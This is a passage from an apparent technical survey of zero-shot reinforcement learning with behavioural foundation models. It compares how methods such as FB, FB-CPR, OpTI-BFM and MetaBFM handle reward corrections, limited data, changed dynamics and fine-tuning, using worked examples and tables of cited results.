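V = λI + the sum of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over all labelled states

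Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The agent then looks for the z with the highest optimistic score:

score(z) = ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z))

The first term is the return the policy for z should earn under the current estimate. The second is large if the policy would visit features the agent has rarely seen, and β sets its weight. A policy can therefore score well because its estimated return is high or because the agent has little data on the features it would visit.

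In the three-state environment, for example, the rewards after the second correction are 1 for s0, −1 for s1 and 0.5 for s2, but the agent doesn't know them. Let each state have its own feature, with λ = β = 1, and let the agent spend each episode collecting 99 labels in one state.

| Behaviour | Score at the start | After an episode in s1 | After one in s2 | After one in s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
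| Move to s1 | 10 | −8.9 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| Move to s2 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Stay in s0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.9 |

All three behaviours start out looking equally promising, and the agent happens to try s1 first. The bad rewards there lower its score, so the agent moves to s2 in the next episode. s2 turns out to be decent, but staying in s0 might still be better, so the agent tries that next and sticks with it because neither alternative looks better.

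When the task vector z is continuous, the agent can't score every value, so it scores 128 random candidates from the region its labels haven't ruled out. Updating the estimate takes on the order of d² operations. Choosing a candidate and updating the estimate took 3.6 milliseconds per step on a graphics card, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for only running a policy. Both fit easily within the 50 milliseconds of an Ant step.

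Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with four rewards each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched the policies that the usual regression finds from 50,000 labels. In a variant, the agent collects a label only if it would shrink the uncertainty by more than a set amount. On the easier tasks, this cut the number of labels by about a factor of ten without hurting performance, although the agent needed more episodes to collect a given number of labels. If the same reduction held for the bystander reward, labelling would take about 25 minutes instead of the 4 hours that 5,000 labels require.

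Reducing the number of labels this way requires environment steps, which an ordinary query does not need. At Ant's speed, 5,000 steps are only about four minutes of movement, but the robot has to try behaviours it has little information about, and it may have to fall to learn from rewards alone that falling is bad. A person also cannot label 20 states a second while the robot moves. A version that changes z only between episodes would leave time to label a recording. That version improved more slowly but eventually did as well.

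Another of their experiments resembles a reward correction. A simulated walker had to match a target speed, which began to change after the agent had settled on a policy. When all labels had equal weight, the agent struggled to follow the changes because thousands of labels still described the old target. Giving older labels less weight fixed this, but if their weight fell too fast, the agent could settle on a poor policy. A designer who knows when the reward changed can avoid the problem by discarding the old labels, or by recomputing them if the new reward has a formula.

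For the version that changes z between episodes, Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost over n episodes grows no faster than d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes exact successor features and a reward that fits them. Without these assumptions, the bound grows at least in proportion to n, so the agent may keep losing some return in every episode.

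Five episodes may not be enough for other kinds of reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested OpTI-BFM on a grid of 81 cells with a random reward in each. OpTI-BFM matched the usual inference from a labelled dataset, but its performance had barely levelled off when the test ended after six episodes. A reward that differs from cell to cell probably takes longer to discover than one for running forwards.

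### Choosing policies as a bandit problem

In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) arrive at almost the same rule by treating the choice of policy as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new ones against using the best so far. Here the options are task vectors. The approach is meant for rewards that nobody can compute in advance, such as a user's live reactions or electricity prices.

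The researchers tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with nine features and noisy rewards. Over ten random rewards, the agent followed the best policy after about 100 to 150 labels. Labelling every cell once would have taken 81, so the method saved no labels here. The timing also partly reflects a schedule chosen by hand, because the researchers began reducing the exploration bonus at step 50 and removed it at step 150.

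The agent explored only what its features could distinguish. When each feature stood for a block of cells, the agent had no incentive to visit the far corner of a block it had already entered. If a corrected reward penalised only that corner, the agent might never encounter the penalty. Bagot and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and plan to test it on harder environments. The evidence for OpTI-BFM is stronger because it worked on simulated robots with task vectors of 50 numbers.

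### The time that no method removes

Even when the corrected reward is a formula and the query takes a few seconds, someone has to run the new policy, notice what is wrong and write the next correction. Suppose this takes 20 minutes per correction, with a little over 8 spent watching ten Ant episodes and the rest spent working out the fault and editing the reward. The table compares full retraining with a 10-second query, using three of the training times given earlier and assuming each task had a zero-shot agent.

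| Task | Fresh training run | One correction with retraining | One correction with a query | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking, fast simulator | 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.7 times |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | 1.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 20 minutes | 6.6 times |
| Racing in Gran Turismo 7 | 10 days | 10 days | 20 minutes | About 700 times |

In the first row, the query is 90 times faster than the training run, but the whole correction is only 1.7 times faster. If continued training took a fifth as long as a fresh run, it would need 3 minutes, and the query would save less than 3 minutes out of 23. A faster query would barely help, because the designer's work already takes 99% of the time. In the last row, the query removes nearly all the waiting, but the designer still works for the same 20 minutes.

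Automated reward search can take over some of this work. *Causal Reward World Models* has a language model write 16 rewards at a time, and a zero-shot agent that takes 12 seconds per reward could act on all of them in about three minutes. But a search like the one by Li and colleagues relies on a predefined measure of success. Without one, a person could judge the rewards by watching the agent, but watching ten Ant episodes for each of the 16 rewards would take 2 hours and 13 minutes.

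Even when an agent earns a high reward, someone still needs to watch how it behaves. Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of their zero-shot humanoid agent with clips of TD3 agents trained separately for each reward. The TD3 agents had earned more reward, but the raters found the zero-shot agent's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%.

Rare faults take the longest to find by watching. If a fault appears in one episode out of 100, a designer has to watch 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 50 seconds each, that takes more than four hours. A program can check for falls or high torques much faster, but only after someone has thought to look for them.

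## How zero-shot policies compare with policies trained for the reward

A query that takes seconds is useful only if the policy it returns performs well under the corrected reward. According to Premise 4, that policy is either good enough already or can be improved with little further training. Researchers usually test the first possibility by comparing a zero-shot agent's return with the return from reward-specific training, meaning ordinary reinforcement learning on that one reward. Published averages range from 10% of the reward-specific return to more than 100%, and they depend heavily on the pretraining data and on how the baseline was trained.

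### Eleven methods on thirteen tasks

Early tests of FB covered only goal-reaching in a few environments. Touati and colleagues then compared it with ten versions of successor features, which differed in how they learned the features φ. The 13 tasks, set in four simulated environments, were reaching 20 goals in a maze and four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a two-dimensional runner called Cheetah and a four-legged robot. Every method trained for a million gradient steps on exploratory transitions from three ExORL datasets, named RND, APS and Proto after the exploration methods that gathered them. The researchers repeated everything with ten random seeds.

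FB reached 81% of the return of offline TD3 on average, and 85% on the RND data. Laplacian features came second with 74%. Only these two methods did well across all the tasks and datasets. The averages give each environment equal weight, so the single maze task counts as much as the walker's four tasks together.

The researchers tuned the settings by hand on the walker with the RND data and reused them nearly everywhere else. Tuning them for each environment might have raised the scores, but tuning them for each task would have made the test less realistic, because a designer can't tune pretraining for a correction that nobody has thought of yet.

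The table gives FB's average score in each environment, where 1,000 is the maximum.

| Environment | RND data | APS data | Proto data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 |
| Walker | 654 | 600 | 666 |
| Cheetah | 513 | 583 | 504 |
| Four-legged robot | 606 | 690 | 222 |

The zero-shot policies were weakest at fast movement. With the RND data, the walker scored 890 for standing but 388 for running, and Cheetah scored 827 for walking forwards but 247 for running. The data are probably part of the reason, since Yarats and colleagues found that even policies trained offline specifically for running fell short on exploratory data.

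Touati and colleagues also tested whether learning to reach individual states is enough for an agent. They trained an agent only on such goals, then gave it general rewards and computed the task vector with the same kind of average as FB. On the RND data, it earned 84% of offline TD3's return in the maze and 62% with the four-legged robot, but 17% with the walker and 2% with Cheetah. An agent can know the best way to reach each of two states without knowing how to divide its time between them, and most reward corrections involve trade-offs of this kind. The fall penalty, for example, makes the robot trade speed against time on the floor.

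### Why the baseline changes the percentage

Offline TD3 learns from the same stored transitions as the zero-shot agent, so the difference in their returns shows how much is lost by preparing for every reward instead of one. Online TD3 can also practise what the reward favours, such as running, so its lead over the zero-shot agent includes any return lost because the stored data are incomplete.

The two percentages are related by a simple product:

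zero-shot / online = (zero-shot / offline) × (offline / online)

Touati and colleagues plotted both offline and online baselines but calculated their headline percentages from the offline one. That is the right comparison for a designer who has only logged data. A designer with a fast simulator would otherwise train online, so the online baseline is more relevant, and FB may look worse against it. For example, if a zero-shot agent earns 81% of the offline return and offline training earns 80% of the online return, the zero-shot agent earns about 65% of the online return.

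A weak baseline can also make a bad policy look good. Offline TD3 trained on the Proto data did poorly on all four tasks with the four-legged robot. Laplacian features averaged only 167 out of 1,000 on those tasks, compared with 674 on the APS data. Yet their overall score as a percentage of the baseline's was higher on the Proto data (78%) than across all three datasets (74%). A designer would probably reject a policy that scores 167, however badly the baseline did.

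### When the data are few or one-sided

The ExORL datasets are large and varied because their purpose is exploration. Most real logs come from a controller doing one job, much like the data from the lunging robot. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) examines how FB performs when trained on such data.

The problem, as in ordinary offline training, is that the network overestimates the values of actions outside the dataset. If it gives an untried combination of torques a value of 300, more than any real behaviour could earn, the policy chooses that combination, and the error spreads as the 300 enters the training targets for earlier states. In the maze, Jeen and colleagues found that FB's predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, although the policies earned low returns.

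Their remedy adds a penalty to the FB loss:

α × (average F·z for actions the agent currently rates highly − average F·z for actions in the data)

The penalty lowers the value estimates of actions that have high estimates but don't appear in the training data, for every task vector drawn in training. A second version instead lowers the predicted visits to future states, which makes actions missing from the data seem unlikely to lead to any particular state. Fixed values of α gave fragile results, so the method adjusts α during training.

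One test removed every leftward action from the maze data. The remaining transitions were enough to work out how to reach two goals. FB reached neither, but the version of FB that penalises values reached both.

The larger test used 17 tasks in four environments and only 100,000 transitions per dataset, a fiftieth of the number Touati and colleagues used for the walker. Both penalised versions outperformed plain FB on these small datasets and did no worse on large, varied ones. They also outperformed baselines that were given the task during training, including conservative Q-learning, an offline method with a similar penalty. A zero-shot agent can therefore earn more than 100% of a reward-specific baseline's score when both have poor data, but it may still fall far short of what online training would achieve.

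The penalty makes it safer for the walking robot's designer to pretrain on old logs, but it also discourages actions that don't appear in those logs. If trotting requires torques that the lunging robot never used, an agent trained with the penalty is unlikely to discover them.

### How much of the gap comes from training

Some of the missing return may be due to the difficulty of training FB, in which case better algorithms could recover it. As evidence for this, Zheng and colleagues found that one-step FB outperformed ordinary FB by 24% on average across ten simulated domains, eight with numerical state inputs and two with image inputs. The 24% cannot be added to the 81% from the earlier study because the domains and baselines differ.

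Another part of the gap will remain however well the training works. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the task vector has fewer entries than there are state-action pairs, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. A wrong value does not always lead to a wrong action, and the proof does not show how common such rewards are in practice. But good average returns on a benchmark don't guarantee that the agent will handle the next correction well.

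Zheng and colleagues call any agent "zero-shot" if it adapts to a new reward without updating its networks, whether or not the resulting behaviour is optimal.

### Forty-five rewards for a simulated humanoid

The humanoid in Tirinzoni et al. is much harder to control than the earlier robots. Each action has 69 numbers, compared with 8 for Ant, and each observation has 358. The body falls over easily, so an agent that explores at random spends most of its time on the ground.

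Their method, FB-CPR, combines FB with imitation of human movement. It uses about 29 hours of motion capture, in 8,902 recordings of activities such as walking, dancing and household tasks. The recordings contain body positions but no actions. For a short stretch of a recording, the agent averages B(s) over the states to get the task vector of a policy that should visit them. A network called a discriminator then learns to distinguish the recorded states, paired with their task vectors, from the states that the agent's own policies visit. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the recordings, the agent receives an imitation reward of log(D / (1 − D)). A separate Q-function predicts the discounted sum of these rewards, and the policy maximises

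F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z)

The first term is FB's usual objective, and α sets the weight of imitation. In pretraining, 60% of the task vectors come from recordings, 20% from states the agent has visited and 20% from random directions, so the agent practises human movements most often but also trains for other rewards.

FB-CPR earned 61% of TD3's return on average over the 45 rewards, with a median of 73%. TD3 was a strong baseline, because Tirinzoni and colleagues trained it online with five random seeds for each reward and kept the best result, while they averaged FB-CPR's results over five pretrained agents. FB-CPR collects its own transitions, and its pretraining took 30 million environment steps, as many as TD3 used for each reward.

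| Type of task | Number of rewards | TD3's return, out of 300 | FB-CPR's return | FB-CPR relative to TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Moving upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Poses on the ground | 6 | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 57% |
| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 48% |
| Rotating | 6 | 252 | 108 | 40% |
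| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 16% |

FB-CPR did best on movements that people make often. Precise requirements could also lower its return. In the arm-raising tasks, each hand had to be low (below 0.8 metres), at medium height (between 1.4 and 1.6 metres) or high (above 1.8 metres). FB-CPR averaged 82% of TD3's return on the four tasks with no hand at medium height, and 37% on the five that required at least one hand in that narrow band.

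The five pretrained agents also varied widely in how well they did on the same reward. On the reward for having both hands at medium height, their average return was 87 with a standard deviation of 98. A project would normally pretrain only one agent, so whether that agent could carry out a particular correction would depend partly on luck, and the designer would find out only by making the correction.

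Tirinzoni and colleagues improved performance by raising the number of parameters from 25 million to 288 million and changing the architecture so that a deeper network could still train well. The larger agent reached 72% of TD3's return, matching MPPI, which uses a perfect copy of the simulator. Lengthening the task vector helped less reliably. Performance improved up to 128 or 256 entries, but at 512 entries B collapsed, probably because the rest of the network and the batch size were too small for a vector of that length.

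The recordings were essential. Without them, plain FB, trained online with the same settings, earned 10% of TD3's return. It learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. An agent rewarded for varied behaviour, also without recordings, learned to lie still on the floor in various positions. An offline version of FB did substantially worse than FB-CPR even when trained on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had gathered.

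The next table collects the main averages. ASE is an earlier method that also learns from motion recordings but does not use FB. Only rows with the same tasks and baseline are directly comparable.

| Agent | Tasks | Baseline | Average relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 13 tasks, exploratory data | Offline TD3 on the same data | 81% |
| Laplacian features | 13 tasks, exploratory data | Offline TD3 on the same data | 74% |
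| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 45 humanoid rewards | Online TD3, best of five runs | 72% |
| FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | 45 humanoid rewards | Online TD3, best of five runs | 61% |
| ASE | 45 humanoid rewards | Online TD3, best of five runs | 41% |
| Plain FB | 45 humanoid rewards | Online TD3, best of five runs | 10% |

FB scored 81% in one study, with varied data and fairly simple robots, and 10% in the other, where it had to collect its own data with a body that kept falling over. A designer therefore can't predict how good FB's policies will be in a new environment from the choice of method alone.

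### Less reward, similar success

An agent with a lower return may still have done the task. The people who found FB-CPR's movements more human-like than TD3's in 83% of cases also judged whether each humanoid had done the task in a short description, such as standing with the left hand at hip height and the right hand above the head. By their judgement, the two agents had similar success rates on the 45 rewards, despite the gap in return.

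The difference between return and judged success may mean that 61% understates how useful the policies are, because the reward functions are strict about details that may not matter. The walking rewards, for instance, require a speed within a small band around the target, so a humanoid that walks slightly too slowly loses reward even though it is plainly walking forwards. But viewers can't measure speed or effort from a video, and a designer may have put a term in the reward because the fault it penalises is hard to see. In that case, the missing return could reflect the fault the correction was meant to fix.

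Natural movement may also make failures easier to overlook. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that raters sometimes found FB-CPR human-like even on tasks they thought it had failed.

In 50 further tasks, the humanoid had to reach a given pose. FB-CPR succeeded 48% of the time on the numerical test, and TD3 succeeded nearly always. Human raters judged FB-CPR successful slightly more often than the numerical test did, and TD3 less often. They considered FB-CPR more human-like for 69% of the poses, TD3 for 6%, and the two equally good for 20%.

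### Whether imitating people saves corrections

An agent that tends to move like a person might need fewer reward corrections. Designers often omit requirements that seem too obvious to state, and an agent trained only for the reward can exploit the omission. FB-CPR fills some of these gaps by learning from recordings of human movement.

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this with rewards written the way a person might describe a task. Their reward for running was 1 whenever the square of the horizontal speed exceeded 2, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on direction, posture or which parts of the body touched the ground. TD3 moved in ways that looked completely unnatural, while FB-CPR ran forwards, probably because most of the recorded people did. Another test rewarded the humanoid for standing with its right foot above either 0.5 or 1.2 metres. FB-CPR lifted the foot to a different height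 for each reward, although the higher lift would have satisfied both.

The first reward for the hypothetical walking robot specified just as little, and its designer had to correct it twice to get the robot from lunging to trotting. An agent trained to imitate suitable recordings might not have lunged, because the recordings would have contained nothing like it. It might also have avoided the wasteful gallop.

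But this advantage comes from the recordings, which ordinary training can also use. For example, earlier work on animated characters added a discriminator to training on a task reward. TD3 had no imitation reward in the humanoid study, so the ratings do not separate the benefit of pretraining without a task reward from the benefit of imitating people. Tirinzoni and colleagues also did not count corrections. A fairer test would give TD3 the same imitation reward and count how many corrections each agent needed before a designer was satisfied.

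Imitation also helps only with faults in the style of movement. A humanoid with a natural gait can still walk into a bystander or enter a forbidden room, and the designer would have to correct the reward as usual. For many machines, such as tokamaks, recordings of people can't show how the machine should behave.

Imitation can even make some corrections harder. FB-CPR computes its task vector from states alone, so adding an energy penalty on the torques has no effect on the policy it returns. The designer has to rely on imitation to keep effort low. Tirinzoni and colleagues also found that the agent performs poorly on tasks very unlike the recordings, especially movements on the ground. FB-CPR earned 90% of TD3's return when the humanoid was rewarded for holding a face-down crawling position, but 8% when the target speed in the same reward was changed from 0 to 2.

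## Which corrections a pretrained agent cannot carry out

A zero-shot agent can fail after a small edit to its reward, as the crawling humanoid did when only its target speed changed. Under Premise 3, the agent can produce a policy for any corrected reward. Whether it can depends on which rewards the task vector can express, what the pretraining data contain, and whether the environment stays the same.

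### One feature for two states

In the three-state environment, the agent can stay in s0 or move permanently to s1 or s2. With one feature per state, it finds the best policy for every reward. If pretraining had produced only one feature, φ, equal to 0 in s0 and 1 in s1 and s2, the regression could only fit a multiple of φ to the designer's reward, so s1 and s2 would always get the same fitted reward. The table assumes that each state makes up a third of the data.

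| Designer's reward for s0, s1, s2 | Fitted reward | What the agent does | Return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first: 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.75 | Moves to s1 or s2 | 10 or 5 | 10 |
| After one correction: 0, −1, 0.5 | 0, −0.25, −0.25 | Stays in s0 | 0 | 5 |
| After two corrections: 1, −1, 0.5 | 0, −0.25, −0.25 | Stays in s0 | 10 | 10 |

After the first correction, the regression averages the −1 for s1 and the 0.5 for s2 to −0.25. Both moves then look harmful, so the agent stays put and earns 0, although moving to s2 would earn 5. After the second correction, the fit is worse because it also misses the reward in s0, but the agent happens to do the right thing. A designer can compare the fitted reward with the real one on stored states in seconds. A large gap is a reason to watch the new policy closely but doesn't prove the policy is bad.

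Some corrections have no effect. Suppose the designer changes the first reward to (0, 0, 1.5) by subtracting 1 in s1 and adding 1 in s2. The fitted reward is still (0, 0.75, 0.75), so the task vector and the policy stay the same. If the agent was moving to s1, it keeps doing so and earns 0, when it could earn 15 in s2.

### How many features an exact agent needs

FB has a similar limit. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB agent needs a task vector with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs.

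Subtracting the discounted average Q-value of the next state-action pair from the Q-value of the current pair gives the reward, so two different rewards never have the same Q-values under one policy. If the task vector has too few dimensions, however, some pairs of different rewards share a task vector, and the agent predicts the same Q-values for both rewards in a pair. At least one of those predictions must be wrong.

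Zheng and colleagues show that the errors can be arbitrarily large by using a reward whose task vector is zero. With the single feature above, the reward (0, 1, −1) has a zero task vector because its two parts cancel. The agent predicts a value of 0 for everything, although moving to s1 is worth 10. If the designer multiplies the reward by 100, the prediction is still 0 but the true value is 1,000. This scaling doesn't change which policy is best, so the size of the error matters less to a designer than the cancellation, which leaves the agent with no basis for choosing an action.

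Many possible rewards fit a pretrained agent's features badly. If each of 100,000 states had a separate random reward, a task vector with 256 entries would capture about 0.3% of the variation on average. Real rewards, such as the walking robot's speed and fall penalty, are much more regular, so a few features can capture much more of their variation. Badly fitting rewards may therefore be rare in practice.

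### Encodings that are not linear

When the task vector is short, FB keeps the main patterns in how the environment changes but loses fine spatial detail. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, call this "reward blurring". For example, a penalty on one spot can spread to its surroundings.

Their remedy computes the task vector in blocks, each with features that depend on the blocks before it:

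z₁ = average of r(s)B₁(s), z₂ = average of r(s)B₂(s, z₁), and so on.

If the first block shows that the reward lies in one corner of a room, the second can use features that describe that corner in detail. Cetin and colleagues prove that two blocks are enough, in principle, to represent any mapping from rewards to task vectors, though they used four or eight in their experiments. But the designer can no longer add a penalty's task vector to the old task vector, because the later features depend on the whole reward.

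The gains were moderate. Scores for precise goal-reaching with a simulated arm rose by 15%, and most of the benefit came on tasks that needed spatial precision or differed from the behaviour in the data. Changing how the agent learned its policies from stored data helped more, often raising performance from near zero to satisfactory. Cetin and colleagues take this as a sign that limited expressiveness was not a key problem in the environments they tested. This is the best evidence against worrying about the span of the features, although the rewards came from standard benchmarks, not from attempts to correct a faulty reward.

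Other results suggest that pretrained agents handle narrow rewards poorly. Frans and colleagues, who replace the linear formula with an encoder network, report that earlier methods did well on either reaching goals or structured rewards, but not both. Zheng and colleagues found a similar split. On five cube-moving tasks that reward only the goal, FB averaged 2 points, one-step FB 3 and HILP 30. With the four-legged robot, one-step FB averaged 645 and HILP 352. A correction often adds a narrow penalty to a broad reward, so the agent would need to handle both kinds.

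### Training for a stated range of rewards

If some rewards have to share a task vector, the designer would like to choose which ones. Ollivier does this with a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards that might come up. Pretraining then maximises the average return over rewards drawn from the prior. Researchers test an agent by measuring the same kind of average, but over rewards that are unknown during pretraining.

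Ollivier proves that the best policy for a task vector is the one optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it. With the single feature, the rewards (0, −1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, −1) share a task vector. Moving to s2 earns 5 under the first and −10 under the second, which averages −2.5 if both are equally likely, while staying put earns 0 under either. Staying put is therefore the best policy for that task vector, and the agent could do better only with an encoding that distinguishes the two rewards.

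The priors that Ollivier's method can train for include independent rewards in every state, smooth rewards, single goals, and a "scattered" prior that gives positive or negative weights to a few states at random. The scattered prior looks most like a task with a few penalties added, though Ollivier does not discuss corrections. Training can also alternate between priors. Frans and colleagues likewise suggest adjusting their mixture of random rewards when the designer knows something about the tasks to come. The walking robot's designer could include falls, effort and collisions in the training rewards without knowing which would matter, but this helps only with the kinds of fault the designer foresaw.

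A prior can also produce an agent that ignores most corrections. Ollivier analyses a case with one feature, a discount factor close to 1 and an environment where the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under both the independent and the smooth prior, the best feature is nonzero in only two states. The agent goes to whichever of those two states has the higher reward, so a penalty anywhere else does not change its behaviour. Ollivier proposes mixing priors to avoid such narrow features, but says it is unclear how much this helps.

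### Rare and missing states

A state that is missing from the data contributes nothing to the task vector, so penalising it has no effect on the policy. A random sample of the data can also miss a rare state by chance. If one in 10,000 stored states is penalised, a random sample of 10,000 labelled states has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A larger sample solves this when a formula computes the reward, but not when a person has to supply every label.

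Even if the sample includes the rare state, it may carry too little weight. Suppose the data contain 99 visits to s2 for each visit to s1. With the single feature and the rewards (0, −1, 0.5), the fitted reward for both s1 and s2 is (−1 + 99 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.485. The agent now leaves s0 but has no reason to prefer s2 to s1. If it moves to s1, it earns −10 when it predicted 4.85. Blurring the two states made the agent too cautious with balanced data, but here it makes the agent miss the harm in s1. Errors in rare states also barely affect FB's training loss, because the loss is computed on states drawn from the dataset.

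Penalties also complicate one remedy for small datasets. Jeen and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. One version of their method lowers the predicted visits to states that follow untried actions, which makes those actions look worse if the states have positive rewards but better if they have negative ones. Suppose a familiar action has a return of −5, and an untried one would lead to ten discounted visits to a state with a reward of −1. If the method lowers the ten visits to two, the untried action appears to be worth −2 instead of −10, and the agent chooses it. The designer can avoid this by adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative, or by using the version that lowers the values directly.

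Other methods also reduce the damage from missing actions. Cetin and colleagues train the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high predicted value. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting how a compressed description of the state will change. This training does not depend on a particular set of policies, so actions that such policies propose but the data lack cannot distort the features. The method outperformed every method it was compared with on five of six tasks where the data had poor coverage.

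None of this gives the agent behaviour that is missing from the data. An agent that continues training online can collect the missing transitions. It also trains directly on the corrected reward, so it does not have to fit that reward to a fixed set of features.

### Whether corrections are a hard case

Corrections may be harder for a zero-shot agent than ordinary benchmark rewards, because they often concern narrow or rare situations that nobody foresaw. This is an inference that no one seems to have tested directly, but it is consistent with the humanoid's poor results when a hand had to stay within a narrow band of heights, and with the gains that Cetin and colleagues found on tasks needing precision.

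However, a designer makes a correction after seeing a fault, so the robot must have visited the states in question. If a zero-shot agent trained on stored data produced the fault, those states probably lie in or near its data, though the better behaviour, such as trotting, is more likely to be missing. Many corrections are also broad, such as an energy penalty, which applies at every step.

The closest existing tests are the illustrations by Touati and Ollivier, in which agents reached targets while avoiding forbidden positions. A fuller test would give a zero-shot agent a faulty reward, correct the fault that appears, and measure how often the fault recurs and how much return the agent loses. The same corrections could then be tested with continued training.

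Some corrections can't be written as a reward for each state because they limit the robot's behaviour as a whole. For example, a designer might require that the robot spend no more than half its time in some area. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that FB methods handle only objectives that add up rewards, and in practice return deterministic policies. A penalty can approximate such a limit, and trying several penalty weights is quick when each query takes seconds.

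But there may be no weight that gives the right behaviour. In the three-state environment with rewards (0, 1, 0.5), suppose the agent may visit s1 in at most half of its episodes. Flipping a coin each episode to choose between s1 and s2 meets the limit and earns 7.5 on average. A policy without randomness visits s1 in every episode or in none, so it can earn at most 5 within the limit. The same paper proposes a version of FB for these wider objectives.

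### When the environment changes too

Correcting a reward does not change the physics, but projects often change both. The designer may fit heavier legs while adding the fall penalty, or move the robot to a slippery floor. The predicted visit counts are then out of date for both the old and new rewards.

Pretraining on data from several environments does not solve this by itself. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that FB averages its predictions over all the training environments. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, the resulting policy may suit neither. In two of the paper's environments, FB did no better than random actions.

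Their method, Belief-FB, starts with a short stretch of random movement in the new environment, without rewards. A transformer summarises this movement as a vector, which F takes as an extra input. Rotation-FB also draws the task vectors used in training from around that summary, which keeps policies for different environments separate. The table gives average scores in training environments, followed by scores in new ones. It includes an agent that receives a label identifying its training environment.

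| Agent | Moving a point through a maze | Ant walking in wind | Scene with varied friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20, then 0.10 | 390, then 250 | 0.40, then 0.20 |
| FB with environment labels | 0.92, then 0.08 | 780, then 50 | 0.95, then 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76, then 0.45 | 680, then 550 | 0.60, then 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88, then 0.55 | 740, then 640 | 0.70, then 0.55 |

Labels help only in environments the agent has already seen. The summary works much better in new ones, but it requires about one full episode of random movement (100 steps in these tests). A real robot may fall during that episode. Bobrin and colleagues tested only a few kinds of change, such as new walls, wind directions and friction levels, and their agents still have FB's linear limit on rewards.

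Grigsby and colleagues compared pretrained agents with agents trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which uses many environments and rewards to teach an agent to adapt from a few episodes. On a grid whose 81 cells change places between environments, pretrained agents adapted to new rewards when the layout stayed fixed but failed when training covered several layouts. The meta-reinforcement learning agents adapted to new layouts but had to train on many rewards before they could handle unfamiliar rewards.

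Performance fell less for a humanoid that had to copy recorded motions. Varying wind and gravity during pretraining raised its tracking error from 117 to 133 under familiar conditions, and adding a learned summary of the conditions brought it down to 122. Under conditions outside the training range, the agent pretrained without variation had an error of 195, compared with 146 for the agent with the summary.

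Grigsby and colleagues built MetaBFM, which learns from whatever training rewards exist and also pretrains without them. They trained it on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, with different bodies, motors and floors, but rewarded it only for walking. On new variations, ordinary meta-reinforcement learning failed when the reward changed to walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM could infer the new task from the rewards it received and kept improving over many episodes. A designer who corrects a reward and changes the robot at the same time would need this kind of adaptation. It uses environment steps and reward labels that are not needed for an ordinary query with a reward formula.

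On a robot-arm benchmark, MetaBFM failed at all five manipulation tasks left out of its training. In those environments, it did adapt to rewards for reaching positions it had already visited while exploring.

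## Fine-tuning a zero-shot agent on the corrected reward

The zero-shot humanoid earned 8% of TD3's return when it had to crawl at a target speed, and no designer would accept that policy as it is. Premise 4 allows for such cases, provided a little further training can make the policy good enough. The designer can search for a better task vector without changing the networks, or continue training the networks, and either counts toward q.

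### Two sources of error

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, trace poor zero-shot policies to two kinds of error. The first is reward projection, where the regression loses any part of the designer's reward that the features can't represent. The second is imperfect pretraining, because the agent has to learn policies for all task vectors at once. The policy for a particular task vector z may therefore not be the best one even for the fitted reward.

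The value of any policy under the designer's reward splits into two parts:

value = value under the fitted reward + value under the leftover reward

The leftover reward is the designer's reward minus the fitted one. In the three-state environment with a single feature for s1 and s2, the designer's reward after the first correction is (0, −1, 0.5), the fitted reward is (0, −0.25, −0.25) and the leftover is (0, −0.75, 0.75). Moving to s2 is worth −2.5 under the fitted reward and 7.5 under the leftover, for a true value of 5. Moving to s1 is worth −2.5 under the fitted reward and −7.5 under the leftover, for a true value of −10. The pretrained agent uses only the values under the fitted reward, which are −2.5 for both moves, so it stays in s0.

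### ReLA learns the missing value

Sikchi and colleagues propose two ways to find a better task vector by acting in the environment. One, Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA), keeps the pretrained value estimate fixed and trains a small extra network, the residual critic, to predict what that estimate leaves out. The residual critic has two layers of 64 units, compared with 1,024 units per layer for a critic trained from scratch.

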